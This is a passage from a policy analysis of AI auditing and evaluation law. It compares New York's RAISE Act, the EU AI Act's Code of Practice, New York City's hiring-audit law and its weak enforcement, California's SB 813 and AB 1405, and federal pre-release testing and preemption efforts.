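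As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is close to SB 53. A large frontier developer must describe in detail how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. As in California, it does not have to use any unless it has committed to doing so in its framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

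New York has put more into enforcement than into auditing. The RAISE Act assigns this work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which charges large developers for its running costs. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November it opened registration for developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

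The office can also write regulations, including ones that add reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps make developers publish more of what their outside evaluators find. I doubt it could order an audit, since the Legislature considered that and took it out.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but they may use their own staff to do it.

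The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the code or in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to test each model that poses systemic risk and to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test it too. A developer may skip the outside test only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. A developer that could not find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

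The exception for failed searches lets developers comply with the code while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives a reluctant developer an excuse to avoid outside evaluation. California's designation scheme could make that excuse harder to use. If GovOps published a list of ten IVOs with their specialties, a developer would have to explain why none of them was suitable.

The developer reports to the EU's AI Office, and the report should include any outside evaluations or explain why there were none. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Unlike GovOps, the Commission can also evaluate a developer's model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model for that purpose.

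The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of fines works. The fines could be far larger than in Illinois. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

For other kinds of AI, the EU mostly lets companies assess themselves. A firm that sells hiring or credit-scoring software decides for itself whether the product meets the act's rules on high-risk systems. The act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, which already needed it. Like IVOs, the outside assessors, called notified bodies, must first have their competence and independence approved by a public authority. But no work is set aside for IVOs alone, whereas a manufacturer that needs a notified body cannot legally sell its product without one.

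### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use automated tools to make hiring decisions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a program recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 30 of every 100 women. The auditor divides 30% by 50% and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.6 for women, then makes similar calculations for racial and ethnic groups. The employer must publish this ratio but can keep using the program under this law. The employer might still have broken other laws against discrimination, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

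Employers can also avoid the law because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the program's score alongside a résumé and an interview may decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to tell anyone.

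In the law's first months, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices from 13.

Some of the 95% surely used no such software, and others could have decided that theirs was exempt, so the result does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The researchers called it "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law. That uncertainty was itself a serious failure for a law that relied on public scrutiny.

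Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the same law from the auditors' side. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law required auditors to be independent but set up no registry or test of competence.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that also found fault with New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller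 called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints.

The department had received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years, though rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a program they have never heard of. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, most of their calls never reached the department. The department's staff also struggled to spot violations by employers that disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100percentbronx (2025) reposted.

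The city has promised improvements. I found no later count of employers to show whether compliance has risen.

### Which lessons apply to California?

New York's trouble with relying on complaints is the lesson that applies most directly to California, because GovOps also depends on complaints to learn of bad audits, and a client may be pleased with a bad audit. Even with AB 1405's whistleblower protections, New York's experience suggests that GovOps should not treat a lack of complaints as proof that audits are sound. It would do better to read a sample of registered auditors' advertising and published procedures every year.

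Auditors may exploit definitions, as employers did in New York. From 2029, a firm must register only if it offers covered AI audits, so it could avoid registering by selling the same work as a "readiness review" and claiming not to assess legal compliance. GovOps could make this harder by publishing examples of what counts as a covered audit.

New York City's low rate of posted audits matters less while California's audits are voluntary. It would matter more if California made them mandatory, but how much more would depend on who had to be audited. The city had to find users of hiring software among a huge number of employers, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. Illinois and New York State also make large frontier developers file disclosure statements, so officials will have a list of the companies they are supposed to watch. A California mandate for every employer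 that uses AI would be much more like New York City's.

We also can't infer much about Illinois from the city's fines. A $500 penalty is less than most audits would cost, although each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the total can grow. Illinois can seek $1 million from a developer that skips its first audit, which is more than the cheapest kind of frontier audit costs, by the rough estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The money is trivial for the largest developers either way, and they may care more about the embarrassment of being sued by the state.

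The city's choice of measure is a subtler problem. An employer could publish a bad impact ratio and still comply fully, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the program picks good workers or treats disabled applicants fairly. AB 1405 doesn't set one measure for every system, but a covered AI audit is still limited by the weaknesses of the law it checks. SB 53, for example, relies on safety limits that developers set for themselves.

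AB 1405 addresses some of the concerns that auditors raised with Groves and colleagues. It defines conflicts of interest in more detail, requires competence and makes auditors disclose gaps in their access. It would have been useful in New York in 2023, where audits became mandatory before anyone had settled who should do them. California, by contrast, has rules for auditors but requires hardly any audits, and nobody has tried that for long enough to know whether an auditing profession will grow.

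### Federal testing and the threat to state laws

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but officials have acted as if one existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

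A government with that kind of leverage can get access that a private auditor can't. But the arrangement is a poor substitute for an audit, because outsiders don't know what officials test for or what result would stop a release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The federal checks overlap more with an IVO's work than with a registered auditor's.

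Trump has meanwhile tried to block state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, which Alston & Bird describe as a challenge to burdensome state regulation, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband funding. The order does not itself override any state law, as Kilpatrick points out, since only Congress or the courts can do that.

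Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House again urged Congress to override them, according to Cooley, and the administration strongly opposed state regulation of developers when Illinois passed its act. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July that would override state laws and require federal audits, had not advanced by September.

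SB 813 is an unlikely target for a lawsuit because it imposes duties only on GovOps and the organizations that ask to be designated. AB 1405 is easier to challenge. It will stop an unregistered firm in Texas from selling a compliance audit to a company in California, and it requires auditors to publish their procedures. The firm could argue that these requirements burden interstate commerce or compel speech. But states have long licensed accountants, engineers and doctors, including those who live in other states, so I expect AB 1405 to survive.

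An act of Congress could do more damage, even without mentioning auditors. If Congress overrode SB 53 and SB 1119, AB 1405 would remain law, but its auditors would lose much of what they were meant to audit. They would still have work under the state's privacy and employment rules, unless Congress overrode those too.

IVOs are less exposed, because a model's ability to write attack code is worth testing regardless of what state law requires. A federal mandate might bring them more customers if the federal government accepted California's designation or a similar one.

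Illinois has tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audits. A developer may comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law or standard instead, but only if that law or standard also requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. If Congress expressly overrode state audit requirements, this condition would no longer apply, and a developer might then face no compulsory audit in any state.
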